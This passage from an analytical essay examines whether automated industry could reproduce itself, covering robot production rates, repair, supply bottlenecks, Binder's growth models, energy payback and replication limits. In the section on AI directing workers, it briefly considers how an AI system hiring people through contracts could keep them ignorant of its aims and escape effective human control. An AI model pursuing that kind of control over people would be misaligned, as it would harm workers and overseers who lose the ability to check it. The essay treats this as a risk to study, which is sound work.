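1X's 17,000 motors would be enough for the hands of only about 390 NEO robots, with none left for the arms or legs, because each hand has 22 independent movements and a motor for each. Figure's target comes from *BotQ*, the company's announcement of its factory. Figure has since shown that it can finish one robot an hour, up from one a day less than four months earlier, but even working day and night at that rate it would make only 8,760 a year. Just over 80 per cent of the robots pass their final tests at the first attempt, and somebody has to find out what is wrong with the rest. Each robot goes through more than 80 tests, so if failures were independent, a pass rate of about 99.7 per cent on each test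 would produce this result.

PrimeBOT, another Chinese manufacturer, has reported the fastest growth. Its daily capacity rose from 10 robots to 240 in 37 days, according to *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Xinhua also says the company went from its 5,000th robot to its 10,000th in two weeks. That would take about 357 robots a day, so the two figures must measure different things or leave out another production line.

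In July 2026 Tesla was "installing the first-generation lines" and had still given no production figure for its Optimus robot, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Claims about what the robots do can also be premature. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive described a fleet of robots performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. But a BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, until some time in March, one robot had been practising a single task outside production hours.

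### How often the robots fail

That chore at BMW's plant in South Carolina later became one of the best-documented trials of a humanoid in a factory. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture to within 5 millimetres, and ordinary industrial robots then welded them. It loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. At three parts per load, it averaged about one load every 150 seconds. The required cycle was 84 seconds, though pauses in the production line could explain the difference.

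Figure aimed for more than 99 per cent of loads to be correct and for nobody to have to pause or reset the robot during a shift, but it published these targets without saying whether the robot met them. A robot could meet the first target and still miss the second. A ten-hour shift at 84 seconds a cycle contains about 428 loads, so a robot that got 99 per cent right would make about four mistakes and would have to correct them all itself to avoid needing help. The robot's forearm failed more often than any other part.

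Xiaomi has reported that the success rate of robots loading nuts at a station in its car factory rose in four months from 90.2 to 98 per cent, which is one percentage point below the rate for human workers (辛, 2026, *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单*). The robots succeeded 90 per cent of the time on two newer tasks, sorting flexible trim panels and folding boxes. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, notes that the robots still need human help and work to a cycle of 76 seconds. That allows about 379 cycles in an eight-hour shift, so a success rate of 98 per cent means seven or eight failures a shift, compared with about four at the human rate and 38 at 90 per cent.

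By November a Xiaomi robot had completed its first eight-hour shift at the trim-sorting station, meeting the day's production requirements and correcting errors by itself, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026). Robots are improving at tasks like these fast enough that the remaining gap in accuracy may soon close.

The best reported success rate is 99.9 per cent over 140 hours, which IIoT World gives for robots made by the Chinese company AgiBot. Eight of them loaded, unloaded and moved materials around the clock on a tablet computer production line from 23 to 28 June 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). The trial was short and the task was easy, but 140 hours is long enough for many small faults to appear.

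Speed is a separate problem. A UBTECH executive said its Walker S2 robot was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human, and only in tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality (Ngo, 2026, *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*). A robot that works a third as fast as a person can do as much in 24 hours as the person does in an eight-hour shift, which may make it worth buying. In South Carolina, Agility Robotics' Digit robots already carry bins at a car-parts factory for roughly the cost of human labour, according to *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors*.

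Robots still have difficulty handling soft materials. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) explains that a robot distorts cloth if it squeezes too hard and can't pick it up if it squeezes too gently. At a trade fair in May 2026, a prototype from the sewing-technology company Aitu took ten seconds to move a piece of fabric to a table. Its chief executive said it worked at 20 to 30 per cent of human efficiency, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). Running fast evidently requires few of the abilities needed to handle cloth, since humanoid robots in Beijing beat the human records for the 100 metres and the high jump three months later, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026).

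### Why repair is harder than assembly

Engineers can make assembly easy for a machine in advance. At 1X, parts reach each workstation in prepared kits, and the tools accept only the right part in the right position. Engineers can't prepare a broken pump this way. Its bolts may have rusted, a pipe that somebody added later may block the cover, and the fault may be in the power supply rather than the pump. The repairer has to find out what state the equipment is in before deciding what to do, and taking it apart can change that state.

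How often a task recurs also affects how well a narrow module can learn it. A robot on a 76-second cycle gets nearly 95,000 attempts at its task in a year of 250 shifts. Suppose one of the five plants can suffer a thousand kinds of fault, each about once in twenty years. It would have about one fault a week, but a given kind might not recur for two decades. As with the sulphur in the steel, a controller trained only on that plant's past faults would be little help. A narrow module could therefore be very good at every common repair, and a rare fault could still leave the plant idle.

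Across a thousand identical plants, each fault would occur about 50 times a year, which is enough to learn a good deal from if the plants share their records. Maintenance could therefore be much easier in an industry that copied a standard design than in the present economy, which mixes old and new equipment. Such an industry would also be more exposed to a fault in the design itself, as with the fifty excavators that share a controller.

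Unwritten knowledge, such as a technician's ability to hear a bearing failing, is an obstacle to automation in real factories too. 潮新闻 mentions veteran workers at chemical plants who have such knowledge. Tan Dapeng, an engineer at Zhejiang University of Technology, told 潮新闻 that robots need to become better at making decisions, working steadily and handling exceptions. Exceptions occur even when fastening a screw. If a nut is slightly out of specification, an experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by hand before tightening it. Industry executives quoted in *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) also say that humanoid robots struggle with departures from routine.

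General AI models should help a lot with diagnosing faults. They can read every manual, compare a fault with thousands of others and suggest what to test next. The robot maker Figure has software that can already trace some failures in its robots to their cause within minutes. But somebody still has to reach behind the machine with a torch, and a wrong diagnosis can waste days. Repairs also require dexterity and judgement together, because a mechanic has to feel when a bolt is about to shear and stop turning it.

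An industry can avoid some repairs by replacing broken parts instead. If every pump is a sealed unit with standard connections, a fairly simple robot can swap it for a new one. The industry then has to make more pumps, which uses more energy and material, and the connections must survive years of heat and dirt. Designers can also eliminate parts that tend to break. After its trial at BMW, Figure redesigned its robot's wrist electronics to remove a circuit board and some moving cables. Such designs would reduce the number of people an industry needs, but faults in foundations, buried cables and furnace walls would remain.

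Construction combines many of these difficulties. The ground differs from site to site, the layout changes daily, and several trades get in each other's way. Fanuc's robots could build robots for a month because people had already built the factory. The five plants would have to put up five more buildings each time they copied themselves.

Robots add maintenance work. Figure has had to expand its repair service as its fleet grows, and it now has procedures for recalls. When a reporter from 潮新闻 visited a car factory that was training humanoids, the robots had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. The reporter had also asked to visit several other companies, and those that refused most often gave the same reason.

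### How many robots there are to do the work

Even if a robot could do all of this work tomorrow, very few such robots would exist. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly output had grown since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
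|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |

The average doubling time is about three years, but growth varies widely by type of robot. Robotic arms, which do much of the robotic work in factories today, have grown most slowly. Humanoids have grown fastest, from almost nothing, but Denain and Rivière do not trust that trend because most buyers have wanted the robots for research or publicity.

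Output has kept rising since. HumanoidMegaHub reports that the market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid shipments in the first nine months of 2026, with most of the growth in places such as theme parks and shops. Counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a humanoid. UBTECH reported sales of 16,123 in the first half of the year, but 921 of these, less than 6 per cent, were full-size machines.

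Denain and Rivière compared the parts in each robot with the world's supply of those parts to find what would limit a much larger effort. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings are plentiful, but precision reducers are scarce. These compact gearboxes turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid uses six, which limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers give the same limit, with 2 million made a year and four in each robot. That limit is about 30 times the output of 2025, and it assumes that all of these reducers go to humanoids.

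The limit would rise as suppliers expanded. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, but making them doesn't require clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think output could easily quadruple by 2030. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. These numbers would be harder to reach if the robots had good hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and robots with such hands could need three times as many reducers or more. If the need for every type of reducer tripled, the present supply would be enough for only about 170,000 robots a year. Simple grippers can load boxes, but the repair work described above probably requires the better hands.

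Cotra guessed that sustaining the present AI population would take tens of millions of people. At 500,000 humanoids a year, it would take twenty years to build even 10 million, and the first ones would have worn out by then. This comparison gives only a rough idea of the scale, since robots need not replace workers one for one. They can work at night, and many jobs don't require a humanoid.

The study also estimates that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 very large factories, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. That is 83 to 250 robots a year per operating worker, not counting workers at suppliers. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage and staff everything, and they mostly set aside robots building robots. Their figures therefore show how quickly people could equip an industry with robots, but not whether the industry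 could then do without people.

### A chain that is 99 per cent automated

Lee expects automation to stop at 95 to 99 per cent of a job. Suppose an industry needs a thousand kinds of task done, and machines can do 990 of them. If nobody does the other ten, the industry stops. It would still need people to keep running whether machines could do 100 of the tasks or 999.

If the industry once employed a million workers and the ten remaining tasks take up 1 per cent of the labour, it still needs 10,000 people. If it then grew a hundredfold without further automation, it would need a million again, so a shortage of workers would limit its growth much as a shortage of imported parts would.

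How soon production would stop without people depends on spare parts and equipment. Suppose an industry has a thousand essential machines, each of which breaks down about once every ten years in a way that only a person can repair. If the breakdowns come at random, there will be one every three or four days on average, and the first could halt production. If every machine had a spare that took over automatically, the industry would run until some machine and its spare had both failed, which would take nearly five months on average. More spares would keep it running longer.

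People who withdrew their labour would have to hold out for at least that long and prevent anyone else from doing the work. Preventing replacement is much easier if the work takes years to learn. This gives a strong position to a few hundred specialists who alone can service a lithography machine, but not to ten thousand people who replace filters, because almost anyone could do that job.

### When AI directs the workers

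Machines already give many factory workers their instructions. At UBTECH's plant, software schedules production and material deliveries. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes a quality system that inspects cars with cameras and sensors and sends feedback straight to workers' devices. BMW also plans to have Figure's newer robot sort parts for human assemblers. Siemens expects the people who oversee a dark factory to respond to alerts. In each case, managers chose the software and can overrule it.

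With a more capable AI system directing them, people could do physical work that now takes years of training. A technician wearing a camera might open a pump while the system identified each part, explained which bolt to loosen and detected a failing bearing by its sound. Firms might well prefer this to waiting for better robots, since people are available now and can climb stairs, feel a loose connection and deal with a jammed door.

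People also supply common sense. A worker who smells gas will stop, even if the instructions don't mention it. An industry of narrow modules, with people doing the tasks that modules handle badly, could therefore deal with many situations that the modules alone could not, because the people would be its general component. This would make composition much easier on the strict reading, but the industry would not be fully automated.

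An AI system that hired people for production work would still depend on them physically, but it might give them little control. A worker paid to replace a part may not know what the part is for, and someone else can be hired if they refuse. Workers at different sites may not know of each other. A company's employees could shut it down together, but they almost never do because each of them needs the wages. An AI system that hired people through ordinary contracts, like the network that Tomašev and colleagues describe, would have the same advantage without coercing anyone.

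Dependence on people still constrains the system. It needs money, a working labour market and workers in the right places, and it could not kill those workers and keep running. A government that understood what was happening could forbid the work or cut off the payments. But a machine economy could escape effective human control while thousands of people still repaired it, as long as they kept coming to work.

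## How fast automated industry could reproduce itself

Net growth, the fourth of the five steps, requires a system to build new capacity faster than the old wears out. If machines could already make every part and do every job, this would probably be the easiest step, because most industrial equipment lasts for years and can help make new equipment of equal value well before it wears out. How fast such a system would grow is much less certain. Estimates of the doubling time range from a few days to several years, depending mostly on the technology assumed.

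### Von Neumann's growth model

As well as designing self-copying machines, von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it put everything it made back into production. In the version that economists now apply to industrial data, each good has a fixed recipe of materials and equipment. When the whole economy grows steadily at a rate *g*, every good satisfies

output per year = amount used up in production + replacements for wear + *g* × stock in use

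The maximum growth rate is the highest *g* that satisfies this for every good at once.

Suppose an economy has 200 identical machines, which can either build more machines or generate power. A builder makes one machine a year and uses 10 units of energy to do it, and a generator produces 10 units a year. With 100 machines on each job, the generators supply the 1,000 units that the builders need, and the economy makes 100 machines a year. If a tenth of all machines wear out each year, 20 of the new ones are replacements. The other 80 add to the stock of 200, which gives a growth rate of 0.4 a year. If growth is continuous, the economy doubles every 0.693 / 0.4 years, or about 21 months.

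Growth depends on the ratio of builders to generators. With 150 builders and only 50 generators, there is power for just 50 new machines a year, and growth falls to 0.15. If it took three machines to generate 10 units of power, even the best split, 50 builders and 150 generators, would give growth of only 0.15, and the economy would take 4.6 years to double. In the original example, wear would stop growth only if half of all machines wore out every year.

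### American industry without workers

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, applied this model to real industries in his four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used US government tables of what each of 398 industries bought from the others in 2017. He added data on how much equipment and how many buildings each industry has, how quickly they wear out, and how many hours a week its plants run.

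Binder then replaced all the workers with machines. Every job uses computing power from a data centre, and physical jobs also use a robot body. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people, because it works nearly all the time. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and replaces about 130 workers. Factories run day and night, stopping only for things like maintenance and tool changes. With all output reinvested, this economy grows at 0.788 a year, doubling in under 11 months.

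Wear makes little difference to this result. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value each year and buildings 2 to 4 per cent, far less than the economy adds. Binder assumes that machines wear out at the same rate however hard they work. If they wore out in proportion to their output, growth would fall by only about 2.5 percentage points.

Today's economy grows far more slowly because a new factory is of little use without workers. Binder (2026) explains in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

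Binder's calculation assumes full automation, meaning that AI can substitute for people throughout the economy. It does not show that this is achievable, and he writes that current systems are not close to it. He accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right, but only because full automation might not happen. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about the series. A forum user who reposted it remarked that the analyses show such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood", which seems right. The model also favours neither reading of the claim about narrow AI, since it would give the same growth rate for any mixture of narrow and general systems that did the same work at the same cost.

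The tables cannot test closure either. They record money, so an item that costs very little hardly affects the growth rate, even if production would stop without it. If a $10 million machine needed a $10 seal that no automated plant could make, the model would still show the machine reproducing at full speed. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, so he in effect assumes that American industry could make everything it now imports by the methods it uses for similar goods.

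In Binder's results, a tenfold increase in the cost of the robots and chips that replace labour cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, though he writes in a later summary that it would not affect growth significantly. Such an increase is quite possible. UBTECH's humanoids are 30 to 50 per cent as productive as people, so even working around the clock, one would replace one or two workers, not four. Binder's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain also comes from a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

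Binder repeated the calculation for 18 developed countries and found broadly similar rates, so the result probably does not depend on something peculiar to American industry. However, he found no reliable data for China, which makes far more of the world's machinery than most of the countries he tested.

### Delays, ore, oil and consumption

Binder also tested what might slow this economy down. Each row below changes the central case in one way.

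| Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 1.5 years |
| Delay of six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment | 0.66 | 1.1 years |
| Delay of two years for buildings and five weeks for equipment | 0.48 | 1.4 years |
| Mines and wells need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Oil and gas wells need five times as much equipment | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
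| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels, at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries replaces fossil fuels, at projected 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Construction delays slow growth because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy grows. At a continuous growth rate of 0.79 a year, the economy would become almost five times as large during a two-year delay. The average delay is about half the construction time, since builders install some materials near the end. Most factories now take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could complete most buildings in three to six months.

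Binder expects that having to mine poorer metal ores would reduce growth by only about 0.02 a year. Copper is the most important case. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's wiring and machinery would take about as much new copper as people have ever mined. Miners would have to turn to poorer ore, which means digging and crushing more rock. Binder estimates that a tonne of copper would take 1.4 times as much mining equipment in an economy twice the present size, and 3.3 times as much in one ten times the size. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron ore is plentiful.

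Oil would run short much sooner. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that making it five times as large would take more than remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

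The central rate of 0.79 therefore describes an economy that could use up its oil in about two doublings. The nuclear and solar rates, 0.50 and 0.45, are a better guide to sustained growth. The solar rate is probably too high, though, because it assumes only four hours of batteries. One reader objected that this would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed.

Consumption would slow growth further. Binder combined a doubling of mining equipment with delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, which gave a growth rate of 0.59 a year. When he used a standard economic model of saving to estimate how much people would consume, the rate fell to 0.32, or a doubling every 2.2 years. He suspects that rivals would consume less than this. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other reinvested half, the first would produce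 about twice as much as the second after two years.

All these rates are well above zero, so on Binder's figures a fully automated industry would easily build machinery faster than it wore out. The more serious doubt is whether a few tasks would still need people. If people still did one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because those who lost other jobs could do the remaining ones. At one doubling a year, production would reach that point in a little over four years. This assumes that people can easily move into the remaining jobs, which is doubtful if those jobs include servicing lithography machines.

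Historical data suggest how much growth depends on automating new tasks. The economists Jones and Tonetti calculated that private businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with their existing machines improving as fast as they did. Binder expects AI to automate the last tasks before the economy has grown twentyfold, but this is another assumption about technology that he cannot test with his model.

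### Getting from the present economy to rapid growth

For rapid growth, the present economy makes too many consumer goods and too few of the machines that make machines. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. Robots are only 1.4 per cent and data centres 0.5 per cent.

The second part of his series models the change, starting when machines can do all the work. A planner chooses what each industry should build, without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months. Energy is the slowest essential industry to grow, because it is already large and new power stations need a lot of equipment.

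If the economy reinvests half of its output and new capacity takes half a year to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Binder also tried letting the planner break up existing buildings and machines for reuse, but this saved a few months at most, because most buildings and machines were still in use or, like houses, had little value for building factories.

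The model's weakest assumption is a planner who knows the best path in advance and directs every industry along it. Competing firms would make mistakes, wait to see whether demand lasted, and sometimes build the same thing twice. The model also assumes that automation is complete from the first day, while a gradual transition would leave people doing some of the production work for years. But firms would probably have begun to build robots and power stations well before that day, which would give the economy a head start.

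### Production methods for machines

In the third part, Binder estimates how quickly the economy could grow if it stopped using methods designed for human workers. The central estimate, which assumes only methods that exist now or existed in the past, is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

He is most confident about removing what only people need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. With construction delays included, this raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88. He gets a smaller gain from bringing average factories closer to the best ones. Another change is to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, a machine that lasted thirty years would be a negligible part of it for nearly all of those years, so the extra cost of making it last would be largely wasted.

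Binder found, surprisingly, that older industry could reproduce itself faster. With free labour, the growth rate he calculates for the American economy has more than halved since 1947. Industry has mostly advanced by replacing workers with machinery, which makes each worker more productive but means that each tonne of steel takes more equipment. If robots made labour cheap again, a steel mill with simple equipment and many workers might be the better choice. Binder's model could use methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for the 97 industries whose products he could compare, which helped to bring the rate as high as 1.84.

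These gains are less certain than the central rate of 0.79. Economists' estimates of how firms respond to cheaper labour come from fairly small wage changes, and Binder applies them to a fall of about 92 per cent. He also did not recalculate the effect of running out of oil. In the fourth part, he reports that an economy without the equipment that only people need could grow at 1.15 a year on today's energy sources, before counting delays, but at only 0.48 on solar power built by current methods. The estimate of four to eight months therefore seems to require either fossil fuels or a much better way of collecting sunlight.

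### How quickly robots could multiply

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, reached a similar figure by simpler methods in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. They imagine a set of factories making "parts for machines which produce parts for machines". Much like the five plants, these factories could replicate only as a group. Davidson and Hadshar do not expect individual robots to copy themselves.

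The world's stock of factory robots most recently took about six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, once AI could do all physical work, the number of robots might double in about a year without any advance in physical technology. They get this figure in two ways.

One way to estimate how fast industry could reproduce itself is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using physical capital worth $5.4 trillion, so they could earn back its cost in about two years. If they continuously reinvested all the value they added, their capital would double in 1.4 years, or in 1.8 years if a tenth of it wore out each year. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI and round-the-clock work to reduce the time to a year or less. But manufacturing also depends on mines, power stations and roads, which this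 calculation leaves out and Binder's tables include.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does six times the work of someone earning $40,000 a year would take five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because the robots would also need new factories, then shorten it because AI would reduce the cost of building robots. They put less weight on this estimate, with good reason, since current wages reflect scarce labour, and labour would be worth much less if billions of robots were available.

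They expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would have to double between one and five times for the growth rate to double. They extend this trend until there are 100 trillion robots, each using 100 watts, which together would take about 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The doubling time falls from a year to a few days on their cautious assumption, to hours on their middle one, and to less than a second on the fastest.

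A population of robots can't double in less than a second, so the trend must fail before that point, and it could fail much earlier. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth. Their estimate of about a year is reasonable if full automation happens, and it is much better supported than their doubling times of days. It agrees with Binder's estimate, but the two are not fully independent because Binder helped suggest comparing factory output with factory cost.

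### Whether chip output could double every year

The main dispute in the comments on the first part of Binder's series was about chips. One reader thought doubling the output of the most advanced chips would probably be the main bottleneck, and might be difficult to do every year with current technology. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chip-making equipment is only a small part of all equipment in a growing economy, even assuming high costs, and that the economy could make up for long construction times by building more plants at once.

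The reader was not convinced that money could expand such a complicated industry so quickly, and still thought a limit was quite likely, though it might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder said he had not investigated chips in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden in one of the larger industries in his tables.

His answer would require building a great deal of new capacity at once. Chip plants in East Asia reach volume production 28 to 32 months after construction starts, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity—but barriers to scale remain*. If output doubled every year and each plant took 30 months, the plants under construction at any moment would need nearly five times the capacity of all the plants in operation. If output doubled every two years, they would need about 1.4 times that capacity. An economy with abundant robots might manage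 this, but the makers of lithography machines, pure chemicals and the plants' other supplies would have to expand just as fast.

More intelligence may not remove these delays. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that engineers at a new plant have to find out why some of its chips are faulty. Contamination, drifting equipment and small differences in materials can interact over thousands of steps, so the engineers must make and test real wafers. A better AI system could learn more from each wafer, but each one would still take weeks to pass through the plant.

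In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect a shortage of skilled people to limit the growth of AI chip manufacturing over the next decade, though they think it could still expand greatly. The expected shortage is a reason to doubt that chip output will grow fast enough to help bring about full automation. It is a weaker objection to Binder's growth rates, because in his model machines have already taken over the skilled work.

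The shortage of memory chips in 2026 is some evidence for the reader's view. Demand from AI data centres has made memory scarce and raised its price, and new capacity has evidently not caught up. But the memory industry relies on human workers and cautious investors, so the shortage is mostly evidence of how long the transition would take, and less of how fast an economy with the right proportions could grow.

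Another commenter suggested that older chip designs would be much easier to mass-produce. Narrow controllers can run on these, so chips would probably limit growth less on the strict reading than on the loose one.

### Energy payback

Binder's fourth part identifies energy as the industry that would limit growth most tightly. A power system's payback time is how long it must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. If the payback time is *T* years, the system cannot grow faster than 1/*T* a year, even if nothing else limits it.

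In the 2017 data, machine-tool makers could produce enough to replace their own equipment in about a month, and steelmakers in less than three weeks, counting everything their suppliers use. Solar electricity built by today's methods would take about 19 months, which would limit the whole economy's growth rate to 0.64 a year, whatever happened in other industries. With today's energy sources, the growth rate would be 1.15 a year. Free energy would raise that only to about 1.5, and machinery and steel would then limit growth.

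Binder designed a solar power system that could recover the energy used to make it much faster than present panels do. Present panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. His would last one year and consist of a plastic film about a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots would roll out over the ground and staple down. A square metre would weigh about 100 grams and take 4.1 million joules to make. In a sunny place it would deliver an average of 40 watts over day and night, so it would generate that much energy in about 28 hours.

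Including wiring, batteries and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line raises the payback time to about 10 days. When Binder also includes the factories that make all this equipment and the delays in building them, the shortest possible doubling time is about 16 days.

This is a design on paper. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped design the system and estimated the size of many of the factories. Some of the technology is unproven. The film uses perovskites, light-absorbing crystals that manufacturers have yet to produce on the necessary scale. Researchers have tested the battery catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but it needs to last a year. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the film needs, would run out at around 100 terawatts, between two and three doublings of the world's present energy use of 18 terawatts. Seawater could supply more iodine, and a different film might avoid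 caesium.

The calculation also covers only energy. Binder thinks robots and chips might be harder to make quickly, because their supply chains are longer. The calculation therefore shows that sunlight would not prevent industry from doubling in a few weeks, but it gives little reason to think that industry as a whole could double that fast.

### The least energy that copying could take

Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy needed to turn raw materials into finished ones. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least a certain amount of energy, whatever the process. For most materials the minimum is between a few million and a few tens of millions of joules per kilogram.

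The best iron and aluminium plants use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, and decades of effort have barely improved on this. If every process in Binder's solar design reached its minimum, the payback time would fall from 10 days to a little over 3. The minimum for copper is below zero because its ore releases energy when it reacts with oxygen, but in practice, crushing about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal determines how much energy production takes.

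Copying the instructions takes almost no energy by comparison. Resetting one bit of memory at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the minimum for the 272 billion bits that would describe NASA's lunar factory is less than a billionth of a joule. Real computers use far more, but still very little compared with a furnace. Physical replication is therefore slow because it has to process material, while a program can copy itself onto an existing computer in minutes.

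### Land and waste heat

Land would limit how large an industry powered by Binder's film could become, however quickly it grew. At 40 watts per square metre, the film would need about 450,000 square kilometres to supply the world's present energy use, an area roughly the size of Sweden. Covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 333 times present use. An economy that started at present use and doubled it every year would run out of land in less than nine years, displacing every farm and forest in the process.

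Nuclear power needs much less land than solar, but nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. If industry released heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the planet would warm by roughly 0.6 degrees Celsius, before counting effects such as melting ice that would add to it. At 10 per cent, it would warm by about 6 degrees. Energy use would reach the 1 per cent level after about six doublings from today and the 10 per cent level after a little over nine. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight anyway.

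People could be in serious danger well before industry reached these limits. A machine economy that covered a tenth of the world's land with solar panels could still grow, but it would probably compete with farming. Growth this fast would also leave little time to respond. An industry that doubled every year would go from covering 1 per cent of the land to more than 10 per cent within four years.

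### What living things show

Living things show that much faster replication is physically possible. The fastest algae and photosynthetic bacteria double every couple of hours in good conditions, using sunlight, air, water and dissolved minerals. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in a day or two. These organisms have full closure because they make all their own parts from what surrounds them.

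Davidson and Hadshar prefer to compare robots with animals, because an animal's brain allows more complicated behaviour. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, so they resemble robots that receive finished parts. Plants and algae, which have no brains, are the better comparison for an industry that starts from raw materials.

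Algae that double overnight are weak evidence that a steel mill could double in a month. None of these organisms could run an industry. Algae do not generate electricity, send energy over long distances or build anything like a furnace. They also build themselves from soft, watery materials at low temperatures, while making steel and silicon takes far more energy and heat.

### Self-replicating nanotechnology

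The last stage of growth that Davidson and Hadshar describe is nanotechnology, in which machines built on the scale of atoms make larger things. They argue that small machines could replicate faster than large ones. An arm built at one-tenth scale and moving at the same speed can make ten strokes in the time a full-sized arm makes one. Each stroke moves only a thousandth as much material, but the small arm also weighs a thousandth as much, so it moves its own weight in material ten times as fast.

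Some of this advantage might be available without nanotechnology. An engineer who commented on Binder's series estimated that a self-copying machine shop built at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. However, ovens and electric motors do not speed up in this way, and a small shop would still need a source of chips.

Binder left nanotechnology out of his main estimates, but he doubts it would avoid the limits on energy. Tiny machines that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and conductors, so they would take weeks to double. He cannot rule out a doubling time of several days if the machines collected all their energy where they used it.

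Nobody has built a machine of this kind, and living cells are the only similar thing known to work. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk, treats self-replicating nanotechnology as too speculative to rely on because it may run into physical limits. The essay instead assumes that nothing beyond current biology is possible, and argues that advanced AI could still be very dangerous. The case for automated industry does not need nanotechnology either. Binder's slower estimates use ordinary mines, furnaces and factories. Even if such an industry took two years to double, it would be 32 times as large after a decade.

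## Whether capabilities would accumulate through selection

Accumulation, the last of the five steps, requires improvements that last and build on each other. Growth alone is not enough, since an industry could double every year for a decade and still be building the same plants. People or AI systems could make the improvements deliberately, which is how industry has always advanced. Improvements could also accumulate unintentionally, if some versions of a machine or program are maintained and copied more often than others. Several writers expect this second process, natural selection, to make self-sufficient machinery lethal to people even if its designers meant well.

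### Improvement by design

If a furnace in one of the five plants loses too much heat, an engineer or a general AI model can try a thicker lining and, if it works, change the drawings so that every later furnace has it. Narrow systems could make some improvements too. A program can vary a furnace's temperature and air flow and keep whichever settings use the least fuel, without any wider understanding of furnaces. But it can search only the settings its designers let it adjust, so it would not find a different way of smelting.

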